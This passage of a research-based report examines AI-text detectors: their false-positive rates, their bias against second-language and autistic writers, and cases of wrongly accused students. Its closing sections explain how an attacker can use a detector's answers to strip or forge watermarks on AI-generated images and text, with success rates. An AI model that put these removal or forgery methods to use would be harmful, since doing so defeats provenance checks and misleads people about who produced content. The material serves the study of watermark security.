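| GPTZero | Under 1% | 0 of 495 passages (Epoch AI); 0.7% of 1,992 passages (Jabarian and Imas); 0.1% to 0.3% of application essays, strictest setting (Isley and colleagues) |
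| Turnitin | Under 1% of documents | No fully human essay flagged in a test of 81 essays, some of them AI-written (Times Higher Education) |

Results on old prose of reasonable length are compatible with the claimed error rates but rarely confirm them. At Pangram's claimed rate, 5,000 abstracts would produce 0.2 errors on average, with about an 18% chance of at least one. A true rate of one in 1,000, which is 25 times the claimed rate, is just inside the range that Nakajima and Mizuno's result allows.

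There is less evidence about Turnitin. Lucky Atamhenwan's study found no false positives among 81 essays, but many of these were partly or wholly AI-written. Even if all had been human, the result would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reported in 2024 that Turnitin had declined to make its service available for testing. According to Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023), the company acknowledged six weeks after the detector's launch that real use was giving different results from its laboratory tests. It ran a further 800,000 papers from before ChatGPT through the detector, and changed how it counted certain sentences, often in introductions and conclusions, to reduce false positives.

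Companies can also quote very different false positive rates for the same detector, depending on whether they count sentences or documents. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Turnitin put its rate for single sentences at 4%. At that rate, a 50-sentence human essay would have two sentences mislabelled on average, and it would need ten to reach the 20% at which Turnitin shows a score. If the errors were independent, only about one such essay in 40,000 would reach that threshold. Turnitin's figure of one document in 200 is much higher. The two rates may come from different tests, but a gap this wide suggests that the errors cluster in certain essays.

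Many of the alarming false-positive rates therefore come from tests that used open detectors with poorly set thresholds, very short texts, or looser definitions of what counts as a flag. The companies' low rates come mostly from tests on formal, older writing, where detectors make the fewest mistakes.

### Second-language writers since 2023

People still cite the 2023 results as if they described current detectors. In August 2026, Do opened advice to British universities with the 61% figure and concluded that detectors make the most mistakes on the work of students who learned English later. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review on medical students, gives a median false positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers across six experiments, against 3.2% for native writers. The non-native median is close to the 2023 result and far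 above any rate in the commercial audits described here.

More recent evidence points to a much smaller gap, or none. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or among applicants who had submitted scores from the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. This is the most relevant result for current commercial services, because the essays were real and the applicants had something at stake. However, at GPTZero's strictest setting, only about 0.8% of applicants before ChatGPT had any essay flagged. These roughly 30 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference between groups.

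Turnitin investigated its own detector after Liang and colleagues' paper appeared. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that the company found a significantly higher false positive rate for second-language writers only on texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. None of the outside researchers discussed here has checked this on a large sample of student essays.

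A detector can also do well if its developers train it on writing by the kind of people it will judge. Schnell describes a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native writers. The 2023 study tested general-purpose detectors on essays they had not been designed for, so the two results are consistent.

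The risk remains greater for people whose teachers use free websites. Chambers and Kelley found that one such site's scores matched those of OpenAI's 2019 detector to two decimal places. A site like that can give a student's essay an official-looking result from a model three years older than ChatGPT.

### Autistic and other neurodivergent writers

Autistic writers have reported false accusations since detectors first came into use. Chambers and Kelley describe a university professor who was accused of using AI to write emails and blamed autism for the misunderstanding, and an autistic student who called her own writing formulaic. They also describe two academics who ran samples of their own work through popular detectors, got more false positives than the companies advertise, and suggested their neurodivergence as a possible reason. These accounts are evidence that the problem worries people,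 but not of how often it happens.

Chambers and Kelley ran a larger test on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums about autism and the rest from 12 general forums with similar first-person posts. OpenAI's 2019 detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Because the autism posts were shorter, the researchers repeated the test on the 33,216 posts longer than 300 words, cutting each to 300. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, a statistically significant gap of about five extra flags per 1,000 posts.

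Posts from the autism forums had about the same perplexity as the others, or slightly higher, and varied as much in sentence length. These results did not fit the usual explanation that autistic people write more predictably.

The study has serious limitations, some of which could hide a real difference. Not everyone who posts in an autism forum is autistic, and some people who post in general forums are. The posts run up to 2024, so some could have been AI-written, and Reddit posts are far less formal than coursework. The biggest limitation is that the detector no longer represents what schools pay for.

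The overall rate is also odd, because the same detector flagged 93% of Park and colleagues' manuscripts, and the similar open detector in Jabarian and Imas's test flagged 95% of human passages at a threshold of 0.5. Informal posts could account for some of that difference, but Jabarian and Imas's passages included blogs and reviews. The detector gives a probability for one of two labels, "Real" or "Fake", so some researchers may have mistaken the probability of one label for that of the other. If so, a reported rate of 95% would really be 5%. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, none of the three rates is a safe guide to how this detector behaves.

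None of the commercial audits described here reports separate results for autistic writers or for people with dyslexia or ADHD. The claim that the detectors universities use today disadvantage neurodivergent writers therefore rests on personal accounts. It could be true, and a small effect like the one on Reddit would matter to the people it affected.

### Why human writing after 2022 is hard to certify

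Nearly every measurement above uses writing from before ChatGPT, because researchers can be confident that a person wrote it. For later texts, they usually have only the author's word. Do cites a survey in which 94% of British undergraduates said they used generative AI for assessed work. Turnitin found some sign of AI writing in half of the student work it assessed, according to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026). That figure depends on the accuracy of Turnitin's detector, which is what a sample of writing known to be human would be used to test.

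In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram and GPTZero flagged no original research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but they flagged 14.9% and 8.9%, respectively, of those from 2023 to 2025. The false positive rates for the recent abstracts could be anywhere from zero, if every flagged author had used AI, to these very high figures, if none of the authors had. The flags alone are not enough to determine where in that range the rates fall.

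*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles. GPTZero labelled 108 of Pangram's AI articles human and 10 of its human articles AI-generated. Nobody can say which detector was right without knowing how the journalists worked.

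If researchers built a recent human sample by discarding everything that a detector flags, they would throw out the human texts that detectors get wrong, and the false positive rate measured on the rest would be too low.

The last of Isley and colleagues' pre-ChatGPT admissions cycles had a deadline of 1 December 2022, one day after ChatGPT's release. Pangram's flag rate, including "mixed" labels, was 2.8% in that cycle, up from 1.6% the year before. The researchers reasonably assume that almost nobody used a language model that year, but a few last-minute ChatGPT users or people with earlier tools could have contributed to the rise.

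Old samples also miss changes in how people write. People who read chatbot prose every day may pick up its phrases even if they never write with a chatbot. Park and colleagues suggest that recent human writing increasingly resembles detectors' training text. Their data cannot confirm this, because the detectors disagreed and some of the later authors probably used AI. After 2022, OpenAI's 2019 detector flagged more of the unedited manuscripts than before, while MAGE flagged fewer.

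Researchers can collect new human texts by supervising people as they write. Hao, who works for the organisation that runs the GRE, points out that proctored exams provide large numbers of essays on known questions under controlled conditions. Software can also record keystrokes, including the pauses, bursts of typing and revisions that are mostly missing when someone pastes in finished text. But exam essays are short and timed, so error rates on them may not apply to coursework that students draft over several weeks with sources and a spelling checker.

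## What happens to people who are wrongly flagged

How much a false positive harms someone depends largely on how other people respond to it. A student may face an integrity office, a panel and an appeal, while a freelance writer may lose the job without a hearing.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in an essay for a world civilisation course. Newby has autism and belonged to an Adelphi support programme, and one of its tutors had helped with the essay. Ten days later the professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero after Turnitin scored it as 100% AI.

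Marber (2026), the judge who later heard the case, described what happened next in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*. At a meeting on 20 November, Newby denied that AI had written the essay but, by Oelze's account, said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant that corrects text and can also generate it. Oelze reported him the same day and recommended a three-hour course on academic integrity. Newby objected in writing and enclosed results from two other detectors his parents had run, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT. Both put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

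On 3 December the university's integrity officer notified Newby that he was responsible for a violation. He had 30 days to attend a plagiarism workshop, or the university would block his registration. The notice surprised even Oelze, who had expected the integrity office to review the file and make its own decision. Oelze emailed Newby that the system seemed to treat him "as responsible unless you contest the claim again", and advised him to contest it. Newby appealed to the same officer, who turned him down two days later. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that his parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second offence could mean expulsion.

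The case went to the Supreme Court in Nassau County, a trial court despite its name. On 28 January 2026 the judge annulled the finding, cancelled the sanction and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. The professor's email had undermined the accusation. Adelphi had also broken its own code of conduct, which entitles students to an adviser of their choice and a meaningful hearing. The integrity officer had ignored the two other detector results, and the right to appeal meant little because he ruled on the appeal against his own decision.

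CBS News reported incorrectly that the court had found that Newby did not use AI. A New York court reviewing discipline at a private university decides only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules. The court also did not rule on how reliable Turnitin is. The two 0% results would have been weak proof that Newby did not use AI, since detectors also miss AI text, but Adelphi had started from a single detector score.

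### How a score becomes a finding

Other universities have also used the default that surprised Oelze, in which a penalty applies unless the student contests it. Times Higher Education's *It is too easy to falsely accuse a student of using AI* is a lawyer's account of a student, Emily, whose university told her it had already recorded an offence against her. The attached Turnitin report showed no matches with other work, so her lawyer had to ask for the correct one. When the lawyer objected that nobody had heard her side, the department replied that the penalty would apply only if she did not contest it. Under this rule, a student who doesn't reply because they are frightened or don't understand the letter can be found guilty.

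Turnitin says that its score should not be the sole basis for action against a student, and universities have similar rules. The University at Buffalo, for example, requires a preponderance of evidence, meaning that misconduct must be more likely than not, and says that instructors need evidence beyond the software's results. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* describes a final-year student there whom the university accused of cheating on three assignments based on Turnitin's results. She proved that she had not cheated, then started a petition against the software that drew more than 1,000 signatures.

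The burden of proof fell on her, and students elsewhere describe the same experience. In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, Bergin (2025) reported for the Australian broadcaster ABC that integrity officers at Australian Catholic University (ACU) had asked students for handwritten notes, typed notes and internet search histories. The university says it has since ended this practice. Turnitin had marked 84% of one paramedic student's essay as AI-generated. He supplied dozens of pages of evidence, but when he asked for the university's evidence, it sent him his own essay without the highlighting.

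Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months for Australian Catholic University to clear her. During that time she applied for graduate posts with a transcript that read "results withheld", and she believes this was part of the reason she didn't get one. Nobody can confirm that, but the delay happened before any finding, so an appeal could not have undone it.

In August 2024, ACU told staff in its *Turnitin enhanced similarity report* that it would dismiss any case based on the AI score alone, and it says it did so. Emails and documents cited by the ABC indicate that staff regularly relied on Turnitin's report by itself. Even when the university dismisses a case, the student has already been through an investigation.

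ACU would not say how many students it had wrongly accused, and the available figures are hard to reconcile. Internal documents showed nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university calls those figures "substantially overstated", and says it dismissed about a quarter of referrals and that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI. By the internal figures, only about 600 referrals had nothing to do with AI. If these made up half of the confirmed breaches, there were at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches, and the university dismissed only about 1,500 referrals. Either the other 3,300 or so ended in another way, or one set of figures is wrong.

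### What a student can offer in defence

The best defence is a record made while writing. The ABA Journal describes a law student who was accused over an appellate brief that had taken her eight weeks. She had kept plenty of documentation and her instructor's feedback, and the school dismissed the case. The student magazine Farrago reports that integrity officers at the University of Melbourne ask for drafts, editing histories and a spoken explanation. Accused students cannot run the most direct test, a check for a text watermark, because OpenAI and Anthropic let only approved organisations use their detectors.

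Producing drafts does not always clear a flagged student. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, published summaries of AI complaints in July 2025. In one case, Turnitin reported a high proportion of AI text in a postgraduate's essay, which also cited works that did not seem to exist. The student blamed poor record-keeping and produced the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university still upheld the allegation and failed the student on the module. Invented references are a common chatbot error, so the university had evidence that did not depend on the detector.

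An oral examination, or viva, tests whether a student understands the work, which is only indirect evidence of whether the student wrote it. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an international student who did poorly in a viva and received a mark of zero. The student said the university had held the viva so long after submission that the details had faded, and the ombudsman found the complaint justified. A viva can also establish guilt. Another student told examiners that AI had helped with a dissertation, but had not declared this when the submission form asked. The OIA found that student's complaint not justified.

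A student and a panel can also understand the same viva answer differently. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a student, writing in a second language, who told a panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel recorded this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The ombudsman partly upheld the complaint and noted that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for people writing in a second language. Newby's mention of Grammarly was similarly ambiguous. A question such as "did you use AI?" does not distinguish correcting spelling from generating a paragraph.

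Earlier flags may also count against a student, although a writer who has been wrongly flagged once is probably more likely to be wrongly flagged again. In 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek reported on Olmsted, an autistic student whose teacher told her that a detector had flagged her work at least once before. She disputed the accusation. In another OIA case, a student argued that an earlier flag suggested a bias against their writing, because the same software had flagged a previous essay and the university had agreed that no AI was involved. The panel, which had also compared the later essay with the student's other work, gave it a zero and capped any reassessment at a pass.

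Published cases probably give a skewed picture of how accusations end, because they come from people who kept contesting them. OIA's *Casework note* reports that complaints about AI remain few, even though universities say their internal cases are rising. Many universities respond to a first or minor offence with teaching, such as a workshop, which gives the student less reason to complain. An innocent student may also accept the workshop, as Newby could have done, and be left with a first offence on record. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports that the ombudsman has told universities to consider whether detectors might be biased against disabled students and those writing in a second language.

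### Findings that stood

In some well-known cases, the student was not cleared. The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?* describes Marley Stevens, a University of North Georgia student whose paper a detector flagged in October 2023. She said she had used only Grammarly, which the university recommended. The misconduct and appeals process took six months. Her zero on the paper stood, which lowered her average and cost her a scholarship. If her account is right, the detector may have responded to wording that Grammarly changed, and the dispute is about whether the rules allowed her to use it that way.

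The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, over alleged AI use in an eight-hour exam in August 2024 that banned AI tools. Yang has contested the decision in several lawsuits. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) reports that a federal court sided with the university. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the Minnesota Court of Appeals did too, on 2 February 2026. The appeals court found substantial evidence for the expulsion, including faculty members' view that the answers showed signs of AI. Neither this court, which reviewed the university's evidence, nor the court in the Newby case, which reviewed procedure, held a new trial over who wrote the text.

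### Universities that switched detection off

Vanderbilt University was among the first to drop Turnitin's detector, in August 2023. Its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) estimated that, at Turnitin's 1% false positive rate, the tool would have wrongly labelled about 750 of the 75,000 papers Vanderbilt submitted in 2022, before the detector existed. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin had launched the tool with less than a day's notice and no way to turn it off, and would not explain how it worked. The university ruled out switching to a rival partly because it did not want to send student work to another company with unknown privacy policies.

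Washington State University cancelled the detector in February 2026. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026) applies a 1% false-positive rate to the 148,547 assessments that Turnitin analysed in autumn 2024 and gets "almost 1,485" false flags. This is also an estimate, and probably a high one, because some of the work was AI-made. The 0.51% rate that Turnitin has since claimed would roughly halve both universities' numbers. Neither university counted the students it had wrongly accused.

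The memo's stronger evidence comes from Washington State's hearings. Between 2023 and 2025, the university's hearing boards found students "not responsible" in a third of AI cases because the accuser had submitted only a detector result. The university already barred that, so many instructors either did not know the rule or ignored it. The boards caught these cases only after a formal accusation. Davis also reported growing distress and anger among students, and pointed out that they cannot raise a problem before their teachers do because only instructors see Turnitin's AI report.

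Other universities stopped using detectors for overlapping reasons. ACU switched the detector off on 17 March 2025 in what it called a pilot (*Turnitin AI Indicator tool*, 2025). The University of Waterloo in Canada cited cost, bias and its own tests, in which the detector more than once marked human writing as 100% AI (*Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin*, 2025). The University of the Free State in South Africa stopped using all AI detectors on 1 July 2026 (Nova News, *UFS to stop AI detection software across all faculties*).

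### The case for keeping a detector as one signal

Faculty at Washington State objected to the cancellation of Turnitin's AI detector. In WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, they complained that it came mid-semester and was based largely on a use of the software that was already forbidden. When the detector flagged an essay, some had compared it with the student's earlier writing, which helps most in online courses where they never see a student write. They asked what would replace the detector.

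Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, told Times Higher Education that a result should start a conversation between teacher and student. Lucky Atamhenwan, whose test of 81 essays found no false positives, would treat a score above 60% as one key indicator alongside the institution's policies and what the student has disclosed. But he also wants universities to set work that needs no detector. Do, a critic of detectors, accepts that a score can justify a closer look. The Broward school district in Florida, which has more than 230,000 pupils, uses Turnitin this way. An administrator there told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2025), that the tool helps with "conversation and feedback, not grading".

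The strongest argument for this position is that, without the software, teachers will still suspect essays that sound like a chatbot, and they will sometimes be wrong too. Davis's memo cites research in which even people who use AI regularly and are good at spotting it wrongly flagged 4% or more of human texts, several times the rate that Turnitin claims. At ACU, students were still complaining of false accusations six months after the detector was removed, including one who wrote online that the university thought AI had made up a patient's heart rate.

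The argument against keeping a detector is that people are more likely to question a teacher's hunch than a score like "84% AI", which looks like a measurement. According to the Washington State and ACU records, staff forwarded such scores as if they were enough evidence. Keeping a detector is defensible where staff gather other evidence before they accuse anyone and a score can never trigger a penalty by itself. Universities that cannot enforce these conditions have a good reason to switch the detector off.

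### How honest students respond

The best survey evidence on students is the UK's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), which polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. Of these students, 42% said that fear of being accused of cheating by their institution made them less likely to use AI for their studies. This was the most common deterrent, though the share had fallen from 53% a year earlier. The question does not separate students who feared being caught from those who feared being wrongly accused.

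The written answers are clearer about the second group. Several students who thought AI had made their experience worse mentioned false accusations. One described "constant worry" about detection despite never having used AI for an assignment. Another avoided certain words in essays in case they looked like AI. These are only a handful of comments, and the survey does not show how common the habit is. *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a YouGov poll in which three-quarters of UK students who use AI said they felt stressed that a detector would wrongly flag their work. Studiosity, a company that sells student support, paid for the poll, and the figure does not cover students who don't use AI.

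The distress can be severe once an investigation begins. In *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, Curtis and White (2026) identified 22 students, out of 771 at two Australian universities, who had been investigated. More than half reported extremely severe anxiety during the investigation, compared with about 2% of the general population, and only three had normal scores for depression, anxiety and stress. The sample is tiny, the students were recalling past feelings, and the cases covered every kind of misconduct, including some in which the student was guilty. Curtis and White also found that longer procedures made the distress worse, which fits Madeleine's account.

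Some students check their essays before handing them in. Since Turnitin does not show them its AI report, they have to use another tool, as Newby's parents did. Turnitin may still flag an essay that passes, because detectors disagree and some free websites run very old models.

Other students may reword their own work with AI to avoid being flagged. In 2023 the science blogger Janelle Shane argued that a student who used AI to write or reword an essay was less likely to be flagged than one who never used it (Fortune, 2023). She based this on the early finding that detectors often cleared AI text and flagged second-language writers. Her argument does not show how many honest students reworded their work for this reason, and it is out of date for the better commercial detectors. In the test described earlier, Pangram flagged most of the old abstracts that AI had lightly edited and none of the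 originals. A student who rewords honest work with AI may therefore cause it to be flagged, and ACU, for one, bans unauthorised paraphrasing tools.

### Writers and editors

Outside universities, people who are flagged rarely get any formal procedure. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote every word and believes the result lost her the job. The client told NPR that she had chosen another writer for experience and fit. McGraw was paid for the samples and let the matter drop, so nobody has established whether the detectors were wrong or whether their results affected the client's decision.

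Janelle Shane got a clear false positive in late 2022 after running passages from a book published in 2019 through a detector, which reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one of them. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to NPR that a detector based on perplexity may flag text from a language model's own training data because that text is unusually predictable to the model. If that is the cause, published authors are at particular risk when someone checks their older work, while an unpublished sample like McGraw's would not have the problem.

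Researchers using Pangram named three *Wall Street Journal* op-eds as AI-generated. Requarth reports in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that James Taranto of the *Journal* ran the same articles through Pangram. It rated one 100% human, one 44% AI and one 100% AI, and the researchers' database gave a third set of labels. One op-ed writer said he never uses AI, and another said he uses ChatGPT only to check grammar. Changes to the detector between scans, or stray text copied in with an article, could explain the disagreement, but neither would show which result was right.

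Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, had to close its submissions portal for a time in February 2023, after monthly submissions doubled from about 1,100 in 2021. He does not screen manuscripts with detectors himself, but thinks they could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He told NPR that flagged submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". Rejection without an accusation protects a writer's reputation, but an honest writer won't know that a detector was involved. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, has warned that authors can also lose publishing contracts because of false positives.

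McGraw, who says she was not using AI, now avoids certain words and sentence constructions, has given up the em dash and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose. These changes probably do little to keep her from being flagged, since Callison-Burch says that detectors weigh patterns across a whole piece.

### Genuine photographs

A false label on a news photograph harms people besides the photographer, because it gives anyone who dislikes what the picture shows a reason to dismiss it. False labels are easy to get. In the test described earlier, at least one of three detectors wrongly flagged about a fifth of the genuine images. Someone who wants to discredit a real picture of an attack can try several free tools and post the one positive result, and viewers will not see the negative ones. Requiring several detectors to agree would prevent most such errors, but only if the person checking wants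 the right answer.

A photographer whose camera adds signed metadata can respond to a claim that a photo is AI-generated by showing the original file. The copy people are arguing about online may be a screenshot, which doesn't carry the signature.

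## Removing a watermark with the detector's help

The usual argument against making a watermark detector public is that it would help people remove the watermark. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their text watermark detectors private.

A detection oracle is a detector that an attacker can query repeatedly. The attacker learns from each answer whether an altered copy is above or below the detection threshold. After enough answers, the attacker knows roughly how much change is needed and can stop there. Anyone can remove a watermark by destroying the content, so the detector mainly helps the attacker remove it with less damage. Removal experiments therefore report how much the altered copy differs from the original as well as how often the mark disappeared.

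Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledged this risk when they proposed the green list and suggested monitoring who uses the detector. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) points out that the problem affects any detector that gives a yes-or-no answer. Short computer programs are especially vulnerable. If a file has only 10 to 30 places that can carry the mark, an attacker needs roughly one query per place.

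### From music players to the BOWS contest

Researchers described the problem in the 1990s, while watermarking images and music to protect copyright. According to *VOW* (2026), Linnartz and van Dijk analysed how much information repeated yes-or-no answers leak, and Kalker and colleagues estimated a secret watermark pattern from a detector's behaviour alone. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), an industry group, then opened a detector to the public to imitate one inside a digital music player. *Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for 3D scenes, recounts that attackers evaded it without a description of how it worked. A member of one of the teams that analysed SDMI wrote on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2006) that watermarks work best when their location is secret and the public has no device that tests for them.

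The BOWS contest (Break Our Watermarking System) measured how much access to a detector helps an attacker. A European network of cryptography researchers opened it in December 2005 with three watermarked greyscale pictures and a web page that reported whether an altered copy still carried the mark. Contestants had to remove the mark while keeping the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) above 30 decibels. PSNR measures how closely an altered picture matches the original. A higher value means a closer match, and a drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error.

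In *Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, Westfeld (2006) darkened one picture until it had only three shades of grey, and the detector still found the watermark. Random noise strong enough to remove the mark visibly ruined the pictures, lowering the PSNR (higher means closer to the original) to between 17 and 20 dB. By querying the detector about 100,000 times per picture, Westfeld removed the mark at 57 to 61 dB. About 95% of the pixels were unchanged, and none had moved by more than 4 of the 255 brightness steps.

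The organisers kept the watermarking algorithm secret for the contest's first three months, but that did not protect the watermark either. In *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*, Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007) describe how they worked out much of the algorithm's design from the detector's answers, mainly by noting which kinds of extreme damage the mark survived. They won that phase with an average of 39.2 dB, and estimate that someone who knows the common designs needs only dozens of queries to do this.

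Machine-learning researchers later ran into the same problem in a different form. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, showed that an attack on a watermark detector and an attack on a classifier are one optimisation problem. The attacker has a marked file x and looks for the smallest change t that moves it across the detector's boundary:

minimise d(t) subject to f(x + t) = "no watermark"

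Here f is the detector and d(t) is the size of the change. If f is instead a program that recognises handwritten digits, and the attacker wants it to read a 5 as an 8, the solution is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Attack methods and some defences carry over between the two fields.

### Image detectors without a secret key

A classic watermark detector combines a known procedure with a secret key, so its owner can publish the procedure and keep the key. In many recent image watermarks, one neural network adds the mark and another reads it, with no separate key to withhold. Gesny and Giboulot (2026) argue in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* that publishing the network that reads the mark completely compromises the watermark. Anyone who has that network can erase the mark or copy it onto another picture, and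 the network is also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Gesny and Giboulot compared two neural watermarks, Videoseal and TrustMark, with Broken Arrows, a keyed scheme from 2008. They marked 200 photographs with each and set every detector to a false positive rate of one in a million. An attacker with full access to a neural detector could erase its mark with changes at around 60 dB (a higher figure means a smaller change), which is close to the rounding error of an ordinary image file. For Broken Arrows, the attacker also had the secret key, but erasing the mark from every picture still took changes of about 40 dB, roughly 100 times the squared error needed for the neural marks.

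The gap persisted when attackers got only yes-or-no answers and had 2,000 queries per picture. Removing the Broken Arrows mark from every picture lowered picture quality by nearly 15 dB more than removing the neural marks, which is about 30 times the squared error. Without any detector, though, the neural marks were about as robust as Broken Arrows. Erasing any of the three then meant degrading the picture to 30 dB or below. Gesny and Giboulot left out cropping and rotation, which neural methods usually handle.

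Google's SynthID Detector and OpenAI's verification page let the public submit queries but don't release the software, so the yes-or-no test is the closer comparison for them. The experiment tested neither service, and its results for Videoseal and TrustMark may not apply to these services.

*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) gives a mathematical proof that one watermark design for AI-generated images resists removal. The proof covers attackers who send their queries to the detector as a batch and whose changes to the image stay below a fixed size. Westfeld had more freedom, because each query could depend on the answers to the previous ones.

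### Four levels of access to a text detector

How much a text detector helps someone remove a watermark depends on what it returns. The most thorough measurements come from *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta and the University of Maryland that distinguishes four levels of access.

| Access | What the attacker sees | What it adds |
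|---|---|---|
| No detector | Nothing | The attacker rewrites blindly |
| Yes/no verdict | "Watermarked" or "not watermarked" | Shows when to stop |
| Score | A p-value for the whole text | Comparing answers gives an estimate of each word's effect |
| Word-level scores | The contribution of every word | Shows exactly where the mark is strong or weak |

The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high as the text under test. Milis and colleagues expect it to be nearly as useful to an attacker as word-level scores, although it seems to reveal much less and would require at least twice as many queries.

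Attacks using a detector's score were already strong in 2024. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested them against three text watermarks, including the green list, on the open model Llama 2. The attacker could see the detector's score and, for removal, also the model's five most likely words at each position, which some AI companies show to developers. Removal succeeded on 96% to 100% of texts, depending on the watermark. For the green list it took an average of 2.4 queries per token, or about 480 for a 200-token passage. The text was as fluent as before, judging by its perplexity. Forgery, which makes the detector flag other text as carrying the model's watermark, succeeded on 85% to 98% of texts with about three queries per token.

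Those figures do not show how much the detector contributed, because they include no comparison with an attacker who rewrites the text without it. Milis and colleagues supply that comparison. They had Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, write 1,000 watermarked answers to everyday questions, averaging 360 tokens. They tried to remove the marks either by having a smaller model rephrase the whole answer or by replacing individual words. For forgery, they started from 1,000 human-written answers to the same kind of question, averaging 220 tokens. They set the detector's threshold at a false positive rate of one in 1,000.

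Their main watermark, Gumbel-max, leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged on average, as Claude's does. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate word a pseudorandom number r between 0 and 1. It then computes r^(1/p) for each word, where p is the model's probability for that word, and picks the word with the highest result. If two words are equally likely, it picks the one with the larger r. A word with a probability of 0.1 needs an r very close to 1, since 0.9¹⁰ is only 0.35. The chosen words therefore tend to have high values of r.

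The detector recomputes r for each token and adds up −ln(1 − r), which is large when r is near 1. In unmarked text each token contributes 1 on average, so a 360-token answer scores about 360, with a standard deviation of 19. Marked text scores well above that.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when the whole watermark key was behind the detector.

| Attack | Watermark | No detector | Yes/no verdict | Word-level scores |
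|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | Gumbel-max | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by rephrasing | Green list | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Removal by replacing 10% of words | Gumbel-max | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Removal by replacing 10% of words | Green list | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | Gumbel-max | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | Green list | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |

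When a detector gives a score for each word, removing the watermark by rephrasing is almost certain to work, and forging it succeeds up to 79% of the time. Without those scores, forgery is close to impossible unless the attacker has genuine watermarked text to work from. Milis and colleagues conclude that nobody should release a fully transparent detector.

A yes-or-no verdict helps an attacker much less, and almost only with removal. Nearly every rephrasing of a watermarked answer weakens the mark, so an attacker can keep rephrasing until the detector no longer finds it. A forger starts with human text far below the detection threshold, so almost every version gets the verdict "not watermarked" and the forger can't tell which changes brought the text closer. Across all the watermarks tested, forgery using verdicts succeeded on between 0.1% and 1.1% of texts, and the threshold lets 0.1% through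 by chance.

The verdict also let attackers change the text slightly less. Milis and colleagues measured distortion with a similarity score that is 0 for an untouched text and grows with editing. Averaged over four watermarks, the distortion from rephrasing was 0.054 without a detector, 0.046 with a verdict and 0.063 with word-level scores. The verdict lowered distortion because the attacker could keep the mildest version that passed. Word-level scores raised it because steering away from the mark forces some less natural word choices.

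### What rewriting achieves without a detector

In the same experiments, rephrasing without a detector's help removed 70% to 95% of the marks, depending on the watermark. The prompt simply asked the model to reword the text and keep its meaning. Two other rewriting models, also without a detector, evaded detection on 98.5% and 99.1% of texts but distorted the text more. Results were similar when other open models wrote the answers. A detector's yes-or-no verdict can improve on these figures only a little, and in the tests it added 4 to 11 percentage points.

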